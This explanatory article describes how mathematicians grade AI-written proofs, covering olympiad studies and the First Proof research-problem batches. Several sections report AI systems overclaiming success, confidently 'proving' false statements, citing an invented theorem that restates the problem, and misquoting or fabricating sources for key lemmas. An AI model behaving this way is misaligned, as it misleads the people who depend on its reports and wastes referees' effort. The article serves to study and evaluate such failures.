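# How mathematicians grade AI-written proofs of research problems

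## Why a research proof cannot be marked by its answer

A mathematical proof shows, in steps a reader can check, that a statement holds in every case it covers. AI systems now write proofs for research-level problems, and mathematicians grade them much as referees review papers submitted to a journal. This work is slow and requires specialists, but mathematicians do it because many of these problems have no answer key, and even where one exists, matching it shows less about a proof than it seems to.

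A *system* is an AI model, or a model with software that calls it many times. A *submission* is a system's written solution to one problem. A *referee* is a mathematician, expert in the problem's field, who reads and grades a submission. The referees for one problem or submission make up a *panel*. Grading is *blind* when the referees do not know which system wrote the submission.

### What a research problem asks for

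A school exercise usually ends in a number. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5050, so a program can mark a thousand attempts by comparing each final answer with 5050. Many tests of AI in mathematics work this way because the marking takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time.

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected the problems in *IMProofBench* from working mathematicians. They are still extending the benchmark, which holds 77 problems, 23 of them described by their contributors as open research questions. They ask contributors for problems that require PhD-level insight and tell them to avoid textbook exercises and mere computation. One problem is to find a closed formula for the number of stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges. Geometers use stable graphs, which are networks with a whole number attached to each node, to sort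 curves with singular points. A closed formula is one that can be evaluated directly, without adding up more and more terms as g grows.

One system submitted a closed formula and got three marks out of three. Another got two marks for a formula that still requires a sum from 1 to g, with a very brief sketch of why it holds. Both formulas, if correct, give the same count for g = 10,000, one of the values used in the benchmark's automatic check, so someone has to read the submissions to see the difference.

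A much simpler claim shows the same difficulty. Suppose a submission has to prove that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n. It contains correct calculations showing this for n = 1 to 10, followed by the conclusion that n² + n is always even. The conclusion is true, but the proof fails because it covers only ten of infinitely many cases. A valid proof is that n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even.

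### Three wordings of one claim

How badly answer matching does with the ten-value submission depends on how the examiner words the problem.

The problem "prove that n² + n is always even" has no final answer for a program to match, because good and bad submissions both end with the statement they were asked to prove. Much of mathematics has this form, including many contest problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) that asks contestants to show that all digits of nᵏ, written in base 2n, exceed a fixed number d once the odd number n is large enough.

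If the problem is worded as "is n² + n always even?", it has a yes-or-no answer, which a coin toss gets right half the time. Mathematicians often word their research questions this way. Eight of the ten in First Proof, a set that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) drew from their own unpublished work, are in effect yes-or-no questions. *CHAMP* (2024), a study of competition problems, found that wrong reasoning could lead to right answers, especially on yes-or-no questions. Its annotators read full solutions from four models of the time and marked the first wrong step in each. The share of fully correct solutions was well below the share of correct answers.

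The examiner might instead ask for the remainder when n² + n is divided by 2. The submission that checked only ten values answers 0, which is correct, and gets full marks for an invalid argument, even though guessing seems less of a worry when the answer is a number. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), which had people grade solutions to olympiad problems, calls this fallacy "Proof by Example" and reports that it appeared more often in solutions that include a final answer. This makes sense, because trying small cases is a good way to find an answer.

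The gap between correct answers and valid proofs varies between systems. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took problems from a final-answer benchmark and had human judges check the arguments in solutions with correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Two systems with equal answer scores could therefore differ widely in how often their proofs are valid, so an answer test can rank systems in the wrong order as well as overstate how well each one proves results.

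Schmitt and colleagues attached subquestions with checkable answers to many of their research-level problems. GPT-5.4, the strongest system they tested, scored 75% on the subquestions and completely solved 49% of the problems, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of problems. The correlation between subquestion scores and human grades was 0.51. They take this as evidence that answers are a useful proxy, which seems fair for tracking how systems perform across many problems. But answers are a weak basis for judging a single proof, because a correlation of that size leaves about three quarters of the variation in the human grades unexplained.

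Developers also often use answer matching to train models, rewarding them for correct final answers. A model that guesses the right answer after checking ten cases then earns the same reward as one that proves it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on this kind of training, describes cases in which models reached the correct answer to an olympiad problem through flawed reasoning.

### What can go wrong inside a proof

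A *lemma* is a smaller statement proved on the way to the main one. In the valid proof above, the lemma is that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. An *error* is a false statement or an inference that does not follow. A submission that reads "n(n + 1) is even because n is even" contains an error, because n could be 3, which is odd. A *counterexample* is a single case that refutes a general statement, as n = 3 does here.

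Counterexamples also show why a referee cannot accept the ten-value argument just because its conclusion is true. The value of n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 1681, which is 41 × 41. An argument of the same form, with almost four times as many values checked, would therefore have "proved" the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

A *gap* is a step that the proof needs but does not justify. A submission that reads "n² + n = n(n + 1), so it is even" skips the lemma that one of any two consecutive integers is even. This gap is *repairable* because any reader can supply the lemma in a line. If a submission checks ten values of n and concludes that the result holds for all n, the gap is *fatal* because the checks do not help prove the remaining cases.

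The ten checks contribute almost nothing to a proof. Whether n² + n is even depends only on whether n is even or odd, and given that lemma, checking n = 1 and n = 2 is enough to finish the proof. A generous referee could therefore call the ten-value submission repairable. That would be hard to defend, because the missing lemma is the whole substance of the proof and the submission doesn't hint at it. Still, the line between a repairable gap and a fatal one depends on how much a referee is willing to fill in, and competent referees can draw it in different places.

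Contest graders settle some of this in advance with a marking scheme that assigns points to each step. Ma and colleagues print one for a seven-point 2025 USAMO problem about the roots of polynomials. The solution depends on a lemma that a polynomial with two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero cannot have roots that are all real and all different. A submission with a flawed proof of the lemma can earn at most five points. Graders deduct one point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two of the roots differ. A submission that only works through specific examples gets zero, as the ten-value proof would.

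Research submissions rarely fail so openly. Schmitt and colleagues found that systems tended to make a single mistake, such as an extra assumption or a false claim, that made the problem much easier and the conclusion wrong. They often introduced it as a "well-known result". Different systems sometimes made the same mistake, so agreement between their submissions doesn't show that they are correct. A reader from outside the field might well accept the supposedly well-known result. This is the main reason referees need expertise in the particular area, and general mathematical training may not be enough.

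### Three forms of grade

A *verdict* is a grade from a short list, such as correct, inconclusive or incorrect. The ten-value submission is incorrect. The submission that skipped the lemma would probably earn a *pass*, a verdict that the proof is right or needs only small corrections that no one would have to recheck.

*Dimension scores* grade several qualities of a proof separately. The ten-value submission would score very high on clarity and very low on completeness. A single verdict hides that difference from anyone who wants to know what a system is good at. Schmitt and colleagues combine the two forms. Their graders place each submission on a four-step scale from no progress to full progress, then tick whichever of eight boxes apply, each for a kind of error or achievement.

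In a *pairwise comparison*, the referee says only which of two proofs is better. This is often an easier judgment, but it gives neither proof a grade. A submission that checks the claim for twenty values might beat one that checks it for ten, even though neither proves the claim.

A grade in any form can be invalid, unreliable or both. It is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is usually whether the argument establishes the claim. It is *reliable* if different referees, or the same referee on another day, would give the same grade. Answer matching is almost perfectly reliable, since it would pass the ten-value submission every time, but it is not a valid test of proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena platform for testing AI in mathematics, warns that benchmarks drift towards what is easiest to grade and away from what matters most. For proofs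 in ordinary language, expert reading is more valid than answer matching but somewhat less reliable. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean partly avoid this trade-off because a program can check each step.

Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs of contest problems as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough for one judge to miss is more likely than average to be missed by another. Two judges who miss the same error count as agreeing, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%.

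### The 2025 olympiad grading and what followed

By early 2025 leading models matched top human contestants on the AIME, an American school contest marked only on numerical answers. The next contest up, the USAMO, has six problems, all requiring proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release, before the problems could have leaked into training data. They eventually tested eleven models, giving each four attempts at every problem. The four graders, all former members of national olympiad teams or finalists in team selection, wrote their own marking schemes. Two of them independently scored each problem out of seven.

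The best average was 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems were public. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models released before then, with 10.3. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and those seven produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. The grading was only partly blind, because the team added five models later, including the top four, and could not fully blind the graders to them. This probably didn't change the results much.

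Human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem, but the graders noted that the models almost always claimed success. Two attempts by o3 were exceptions. The models also often found a pattern in small cases of an olympiad problem and asserted it in general without proof, the same error as in the ten-value argument.

Answer tests did overstate what models could prove, as people have concluded from this result. But the USAMO is also harder than the AIME, so the drop reflects a change in difficulty as well as format. A few months later, Dekoninck and colleagues made the comparison on the same problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8%. A good part of the 2025 shortfall probably came from problems that the models could not solve at all, and only some of it from flawed arguments for correct answers.

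The scores soon rose. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points out of 42. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies said their models earned full marks on that year's questions. On the 2026 USAMO, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a score of 98% for GPT-5.5. The same model scored 97% on both the AIME and another final-answer contest, so those tests no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

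False claims of success have been harder to eliminate. The MathArena team took statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model failed if it claimed to have a proof. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, failed on 62% of the false statements, and GPT-5.5 failed on 28%. Olympiad committees only ask contestants to prove true statements, but a referee checking a claimed proof of an open research question can't assume the statement is true, however confidently the proof is written.

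## Verdicts by independent referees

The organisers of First Proof, a non-profit project run by university mathematicians, got round this difficulty by setting problems that other mathematicians had solved but not yet published. They ran four AI systems on ten such problems and had 30 mathematicians grade the proofs in June 2026 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The systems' developers supplied the code and took no part in the grading. In the First Batch, four months earlier, the organisers had let anyone attempt the problems and had not formally graded the results.

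Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, called the Second Batch the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

### Ten solved but unpublished problems

Each contributor had to supply a complete proof, at most eight pages long, that had never appeared online or in any public forum. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problem with an AI system, except through a service that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. They also recorded in advance how new their argument was, how it worked and how hard the problem had been, so nobody could change the stated difficulty after seeing the results.

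Each human proof had one referee, an expert suggested by the contributor, who checked it for clarity and correctness. Some contributors revised their proofs in response. The AI submissions later had two or three referees each, so the human proofs got a lighter check. However, those referees could compare the AI submissions with the human proofs, which gave them another chance to notice a mistake in the human proofs.

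In late April the contributors tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with half an hour for each attempt. The organisers dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because a model's search found a paper from which it followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems. The contributors could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a stronger OpenAI system, because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention.

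This filter removes some of the problems that models can easily solve, so the set is harder than an ordinary sample of research lemmas. But the page limit favors easier problems. A well-posed question with a known eight-page answer is easier than most of what mathematicians try to prove, and they rarely know beforehand that a short proof exists.

### How the organisers ran the systems

Eligible systems could call only models open to the public. They had to receive all ten problems at once and return their solutions within 24 hours, without human help. Their developers had to let the organisers publish the code, logs and output. These rules excluded Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the unreleased full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested,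 to find out what the most advanced systems could do. The organisers, however, wanted to inform mathematicians about systems available to them.

Four systems took part, labelled A to D:

- System A, ProofCouncil, came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that included developers of the IMProofBench benchmark. It uses GPT-5.5 Pro for most of its work and consults other models, including Gemini and Claude.
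- System B, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, also uses GPT-5.5 Pro.
- System C was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself, at its highest reasoning setting, with one prompt from OpenAI that asked for a complete and rigorous proof.
- System D, Momus, came from Princeton and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The organisers ran the code on cloud machines they controlled. The systems could fetch papers from the internet, but the solutions were not online. Each submission was a typeset document of at most 12 pages. The model charges were $3,186 for ProofCouncil, $4,799 for the UCLA system, $117 for ChatGPT and an estimated $1,014 for Momus.

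### Thirty referees in two days

The organisers recruited three referees for each problem from names that the contributors suggested. All 30 referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5, 2026. The organisers also served as editors and gave each submission a random animal name, such as Ocelot, so that only they could see which system had produced it. They assigned two or three referees to each submission, depending on how complex it looked.

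With 39 submissions, the referees had to write between 78 and 117 reports, or roughly three or four each in two days. Reviewing a proof usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, though a paper spends much of that time waiting for someone to read it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the magazine that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

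Referees gave most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. They could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgments.

The referees did not know which system wrote each submission, but they knew that all of them came from AI. The organisers did not include any human proofs, so we cannot tell how the same referees would have graded one on the same two days. At least one contributor also seems to have refereed submissions to his own problem. A referee of 2B (System B's submission to problem 2) complained that its bibliography left out "mine", and the missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. A contributor is well placed to spot a mistake but might also prefer proofs that resemble his own. The decisions show little sign of such a preference, since several submissions passed with arguments quite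 unlike the human ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to the project without conditions. The organisers spent such donations on creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for the referees. None of the money went to the editors or directors. A referee who cannot tell which submission is OpenAI's has little opportunity to favour it. The editors, who made the final decisions, knew which submission was OpenAI's, and they published their reasons.

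### The four verdicts

The referees chose from four verdicts:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: the submission has a few errors that its author could readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- *Reject*: the submission follows a strategy that is not clearly salvageable.

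A verdict of minor revisions or better counts as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decides whether a flawed proof counts as a solution. Some referees asked the editors where that line was. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge correcting the error or filling the gap. The verdict was minor revisions if the referee would trust the result without checking it, and major revisions if the referee would want to see the correction.

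This test depends more on how certain the repair is than on how wrong the original statement was. The false step "n(n + 1) is even because n is even" would require only minor revisions, since any mathematician would correct it to "because n or n + 1 is even" and nobody would need to check the correction.

Some of the real submissions were harder to grade. Submission 2B had an unclear step, but further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the submission passed. Submission 10A took a correct approach but got major revisions, because one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix its problems. Submission 8A depended on a claim that is not in the literature, though the system cited two sources for it. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone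 might prove it. A repair that the referees have to invent is not minor, and the editors rejected 8A.

Referees can still differ over how certain a repair is, but the test gives them all the same thing to judge.

The editors' second rule was that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Submission 7B passed under this rule. Its referees agreed that it was correct but that it did not meet the standard for publication. It was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it.

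The same rule protected submission 2A. The first half of its proof adapts Schwartz's paper on Möbius bands without citing it, in places line by line, down to the labels. The editors thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author's paper for this. Scientific American compares the standard for a pass to a journal's "accept with minor revisions", which is fair for mathematical errors but overstates how strict the standard is about this kind of copying. A pass in the Second Batch means the mathematics is right or nearly right, but the proof may still be unpublishable.

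The verdict "minor revisions" covers two different situations. All three referees of 1B asked for minor revisions because of missing citations, while other submissions got the same verdict for small mathematical errors. Readers can tell the two cases apart from the referees' published recommendations, but not from the editors' verdicts. The difference between "minor revisions" and "essentially flawless" is also not a reliable measure of mathematical quality, since 5A and 6C were judged essentially flawless even though referees noted missing citations in both.

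An *aggregation rule* turns several referees' judgments into one result. Here, the editors read the reports and gave each submission a single verdict, with reasons but no fixed formula. For 1A, one referee chose essentially flawless and the other minor revisions, and the editors chose minor revisions. For 8A, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors again chose the lower verdict, rejection. One referee placed 10C between major revisions and outright rejection, but all three eventually recommended major revisions, and the editors gave that verdict.

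### What passed

The table gives the editors' decision on each submission, with "flawless" short for essentially flawless.

| Problem | Field | A: ProofCouncil | B: UCLA | C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | D: Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
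| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Stochastic differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Lattice theory | No submission | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
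| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passes | | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, five of them as essentially flawless. Three needed major revisions and the editors rejected 19. Seven problems had at least one passing submission, but no system passed on all seven. On problems 3 and 5, ProofCouncil's submission passed and the other three failed. A mathematician who ran all four systems would have had to check the submissions, as the referees did, to know which to believe.

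ProofCouncil has no sixth submission because OpenAI's service kept returning errors until the request timed out. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have received a verdict of essentially flawless. ProofCouncil runs mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem on its own. But the organisers obtained ChatGPT's sixth submission on a separate retry, so the two systems did not have quite the same chance.

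ProofCouncil's score therefore varies with the source. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) counts the missing submission as a failure and gives six out of ten. Scientific American gives "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to borderline verdicts. The editors passed six of the proofs that referees read, and counting a seventh would mean guessing about a proof that nobody has seen.

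Momus also had technical trouble. Its developers found at least four calls that showed signs of a timeout or similar fault, so its single pass probably understates what the system could do. But software faults seem unlikely to explain all of its failures, since it tried to prove the wrong answer on problems 1 and 8.

The contributors' estimates of difficulty poorly predicted which problems the systems would solve. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months of serious effort on the work behind problem 6, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 7, which took its contributors a few hours, was the only one that all four systems solved. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not clearly harder, but tended to be further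 from anything in the literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation, because three systems solved it by translating Schwartz's published proof. He had worked on the original version of the question on and off for about four years.

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3 passed, although the question as posed is still open. The problem concerns a weighted sum of independent yes-or-no events that each happen with probability p, and it asks for which p the sum is at least p with probability at least p. The human solution proves that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and its authors suspect that the full range up to 1/3 may be as hard as a famous conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and for most values of the form 2/k, where k is a whole number, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged these results correct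 and new.

### A new proof, a misquoted theorem and an invented one

Submissions 5A, 5C and 4C show what referees have to do to reach a verdict.

Problem 5 concerns a curve that spreads out as heat does while random noise disturbs it at every point. The curve also gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. An *invariant measure* is a probability distribution over curves such that, if the starting curve is drawn from it, the curve at any later time has the same distribution. The contributors asked for a proof or disproof that there is at most one invariant measure. This is difficult because the push is infinitely concentrated at height zero, and the standard methods require something smoother. The three contributors took four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one.

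ProofCouncil's submission, 5A, begins with a lemma that bounds the accumulated effect of the push. The proof divides time into short intervals, approximates the push on each, and bounds the total with Khoa Lê's recent stochastic sewing lemma. Given this bound, the process is only a small disturbance of the simpler process without the push, whose invariant measure is already known.

The submission then compares the two processes by showing that the distribution of the curve at a later time is *absolutely continuous* with respect to the simpler process's invariant measure. This means that any event with probability zero under that measure also has probability zero for the curve at that time. Uniqueness follows by a classical argument. The human proof also uses the sewing lemma, but differently, and it establishes a somewhat weaker intermediate property.

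All three referees rated 5A essentially flawless. They complained about undefined notation, a citation missing where it was needed, and a first lemma whose importance wasn't explained in advance.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission to the same problem, 5C, reached the same conclusion and claimed a complete proof. All three referees recommended rejection. The submission correctly shows that an invariant measure exists. Its proof that this measure is unique requires absolute continuity from every starting curve, but the published result it cites holds only from *almost every* starting curve, which allows exceptions with probability zero.

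Those exceptions can ruin the proof, as a simpler process shows. Suppose a point between 0 and 1 jumps at each step to a uniformly random position, unless it is at exactly 0, where it stays. The uniform distribution is invariant. But a point that starts at 0 never leaves, so the distribution that always places it at 0 is invariant too. There are two invariant measures, even though a uniformly random start has probability zero of landing on the one position that behaves differently.

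ChatGPT used the misquoted result instead of proving the hardest step, continuity from every starting curve, which it had called the "key point" of the proof. The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

Submission 4C, also from ChatGPT, has a cruder error that internal checking would still miss. Guth's problem concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another that do not enlarge any two-dimensional area. The task is to prove that the side lengths of the boxes must satisfy one of two inequalities. The submission deduces this from a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially the problem itself. It attributes the theorem to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

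The deduction is valid, because any statement follows from itself. A referee who checked only that each line followed from the previous ones would find nothing wrong, and would have to look up the cited paper to discover that the theorem was invented. All three referees identified the invention. They were specialists in the area, and specialists tend to look up a cited theorem that settles the whole problem in one step.

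ProofCouncil's submission to problem 4 received the same verdict as the other submission, though the work was very different. It went beyond the existing literature, contained some of the ideas in Guth's own proof and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. Rejecting both is right if the aim is to count solved problems, but the shared verdict doesn't record that only ProofCouncil acknowledged its proof was incomplete.

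### Easy steps in full, hard steps missing

Referees often reported that submissions worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, called this an unusual "texture", with plenty of citations for the routine steps.

Submission 8C is readable and spends a long time on easy material, but its crucial step is one vague paragraph that appeals to insufficient standard arguments and cites important works unrelated to the claim. Submission 6D solves an easy case, then relies on an unjustified claim to conclude that the proof is complete. Even correct submissions could spend too long on easy steps. Submission 9B, which passed, includes an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

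On problem 3, the UCLA system and ChatGPT each relied on a comparison theorem and an estimate for binomial probabilities. Both cited literature for these lemmas, but the sources do not seem to contain either one. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA system's comparison theorem and noted that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would amount to an open conjecture. The rest of the argument was mostly sound and fairly simple, so almost all the difficulty of the problem lay in the two lemmas, which neither system proved.

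This pattern makes refereeing slower. Human authors usually write least about what is obvious and most about what was hard to prove, so a reader can use the amount of detail as a rough guide to where the difficulty lies. That guide was misleading for these submissions, so referees had to work out for themselves which step was the main difficulty and then check whether the submission had dealt with it. They could do this partly because they knew the field and had a human proof for comparison. A referee of an AI-written proof of an open problem would have only their knowledge of the field.

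Even correct proofs could be hard to check. One referee of 6B rated it essentially flawless but warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was difficult to check line by line. None of the submissions to problem 2 contained a figure, though readers in that area need figures to follow the constructions. Mohammed Abouzaid, another of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the difficulty of checking the solutions was one of the main findings.

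### How much ten problems can show

Proof 5A is correct, and one correct proof is enough to show that a publicly available system can produce new research mathematics without human help. The organisers ran the system, so nobody could have guided it towards the answer. They also published every submission, so they did not report this success while hiding failures.

How often a system succeeds is much harder to estimate from ten problems. Suppose that the ten were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones. For n problems and an observed pass rate p, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of

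(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

ProofCouncil passed on 6 of 10 problems, so the interval for its success rate on such problems runs from about 31% to 83%. Five passes give an interval of 24% to 76%, and Momus's single pass gives 2% to 40%. The true uncertainty is larger because the organisers did not draw the problems at random. They balanced them across fields and regions after preliminary tests had removed two.

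The ranking of the systems is also uncertain. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both answered nine of the problems, and their pass/fail results differed on only two, problems 3 and 5, which only ProofCouncil passed. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would still win both of those problems half the time. ProofCouncil also beat Momus on five problems and lost on none, but a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The referees' comments are stronger evidence against Momus than this count, since they describe incoherent or plainly false arguments in several of its submissions.

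The UCLA system cost $4,799 and passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT, which cost $117. This is no evidence that the extra software helped, though it may have improved the proofs in ways that a count of passes doesn't measure. Each system ran only once. On a second run, ChatGPT might have solved problem 5, and ProofCouncil might have failed it.

The test did not measure human performance, so it does not support the headline of Castelvecchi's article, which says that humans outperformed AI. The organisers accepted only problems that came with a solution, so the contributors had a solution to every one. The contributors had also chosen their own questions and in some cases worked on them for months, while the systems had a day. In a fair comparison, mathematicians who had never seen the problems would attempt them under a time limit, and the same referees would grade their proofs and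 the systems' proofs without knowing which were which.

The scores are for the public systems of May 2026 and are already out of date. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, by then built on GPT-6 Astra, had answered nine of ten new problems correctly. It described this as two more than in the previous batch, a comparison that credits the system with the missing sixth proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people who worked on the UCLA system, warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The stronger model probably explains much of the rise, but the interval for nine passes out of ten, about 60% to 98%, still overlaps the earlier one.

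## Verdicts by developers' panels and open discussion

First Proof's First Batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Its eleven organisers published ten questions on February 5 and gave people until late on February 13, when the answers came out. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much human help the systems had. Abouzaid and colleagues said the questions were not yet a benchmark, and they hoped to learn, among other things, how such answers should be graded.

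### Grading by open discussion

Mathematicians discussed the submissions on Zulip, a chat platform, and a submission counted as correct if those discussing it came to agree that it was. To help expert readers assess other attempts, the organisers published their own proofs in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026), with remarks on the best answers they had obtained from public models.

The remarks served partly as a marking scheme, because they showed readers where attempts tended to fail. For example, the question in problem 2 is whether a single function W has a certain property for every representation π of a given kind. Some of the models' answers constructed a different W for each π, which is much easier and was already known to be possible. The two claims differ in the same way as "every number has a larger number", which is true, and "some number is larger than every other", which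 is false. A reader who knew about this mistake could check for it first in any new submission.

In the organisers' own tests, the models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The magazine described most of the outside submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Experts began to question several credible-looking submissions almost as soon as the official solutions were released.

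Open discussion is good at finding errors because anyone who knows the field can object. Unlike a vote, an objection is an argument that other people can check. But nobody is obliged to read a submission, so one that attracts no objections may be correct or may have had no careful reader.

### OpenAI's six solutions, later five

OpenAI ran an internal model, still in training, on all ten problems and posted ten proof attempts one minute after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct". On February 20, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the list to five. The organisers' remarks and further analysis by other mathematicians had led the company to believe that its solution to problem 2 was incorrect. Several of the remaining attempts were still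 under review.

The first statement could have been careful even though one proof was later withdrawn. If each of the six proofs had an 85% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. But readers could not tell what "a high chance" meant. The announcement does not name the experts, give the number who read each proof, or report any of their individual judgments.

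OpenAI's staff also helped the model more than the rules seemed to allow. They sometimes suggested it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some proofs they asked it to expand or clarify a step after an expert's comments, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called this rule-breaking. OpenAI said the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

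This help makes the proof weaker evidence of the system's ability, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. When a developer's experts ask the model to explain a doubtful step before the submission is final, they are acting much like journal referees requesting revisions, so later graders see a proof that has already been through a round of refereeing. The experts have also shown the model which step is weak, and finding that step is often a large part of the work.

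### How Google DeepMind graded Aletheia

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that they pasted the ten problems into Aletheia unchanged and never asked it to clarify anything. They ran two versions, A and B, built on different Gemini models, then used a fixed prompt to have Gemini check and typeset each solution. The team emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so the official solutions could not have influenced the results.

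Both versions offered solutions to the same six problems. For the other four, they reported finding no solution or returned nothing in time, except for one attempt at problem 3 that the checking prompt rejected. The team had designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers because experts have little time to check proofs. OpenAI's ten attempts included several that the company did not vouch for.

The team consulted at least two academic mathematicians on each problem, some partly affiliated with Google, and consulted more when the experts felt less confident. "Correct" meant publishable after minor revisions, close to the passing standard later used in the Second Batch. The team used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem.

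| Problem | Field | Version A | Version B | Experts who judged the preferred solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Representation theory | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Correct | Misinterpreted | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Critically flawed | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Inadequate | Correct, with dissent | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Tensor algebra | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
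| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |

The vote counts come from the paper's summary table, which lists four experts for problems 2 and 5. The paper's text lists three, but both counts are unanimous.

Neither version alone solved all six problems that DeepMind reported as solved. The experts accepted four of version A's six solutions and five of version B's six, including the disputed one, for a total of nine out of twelve. A mathematician who ran only one version would have received at least one bad solution, with no indication of which solutions were bad.

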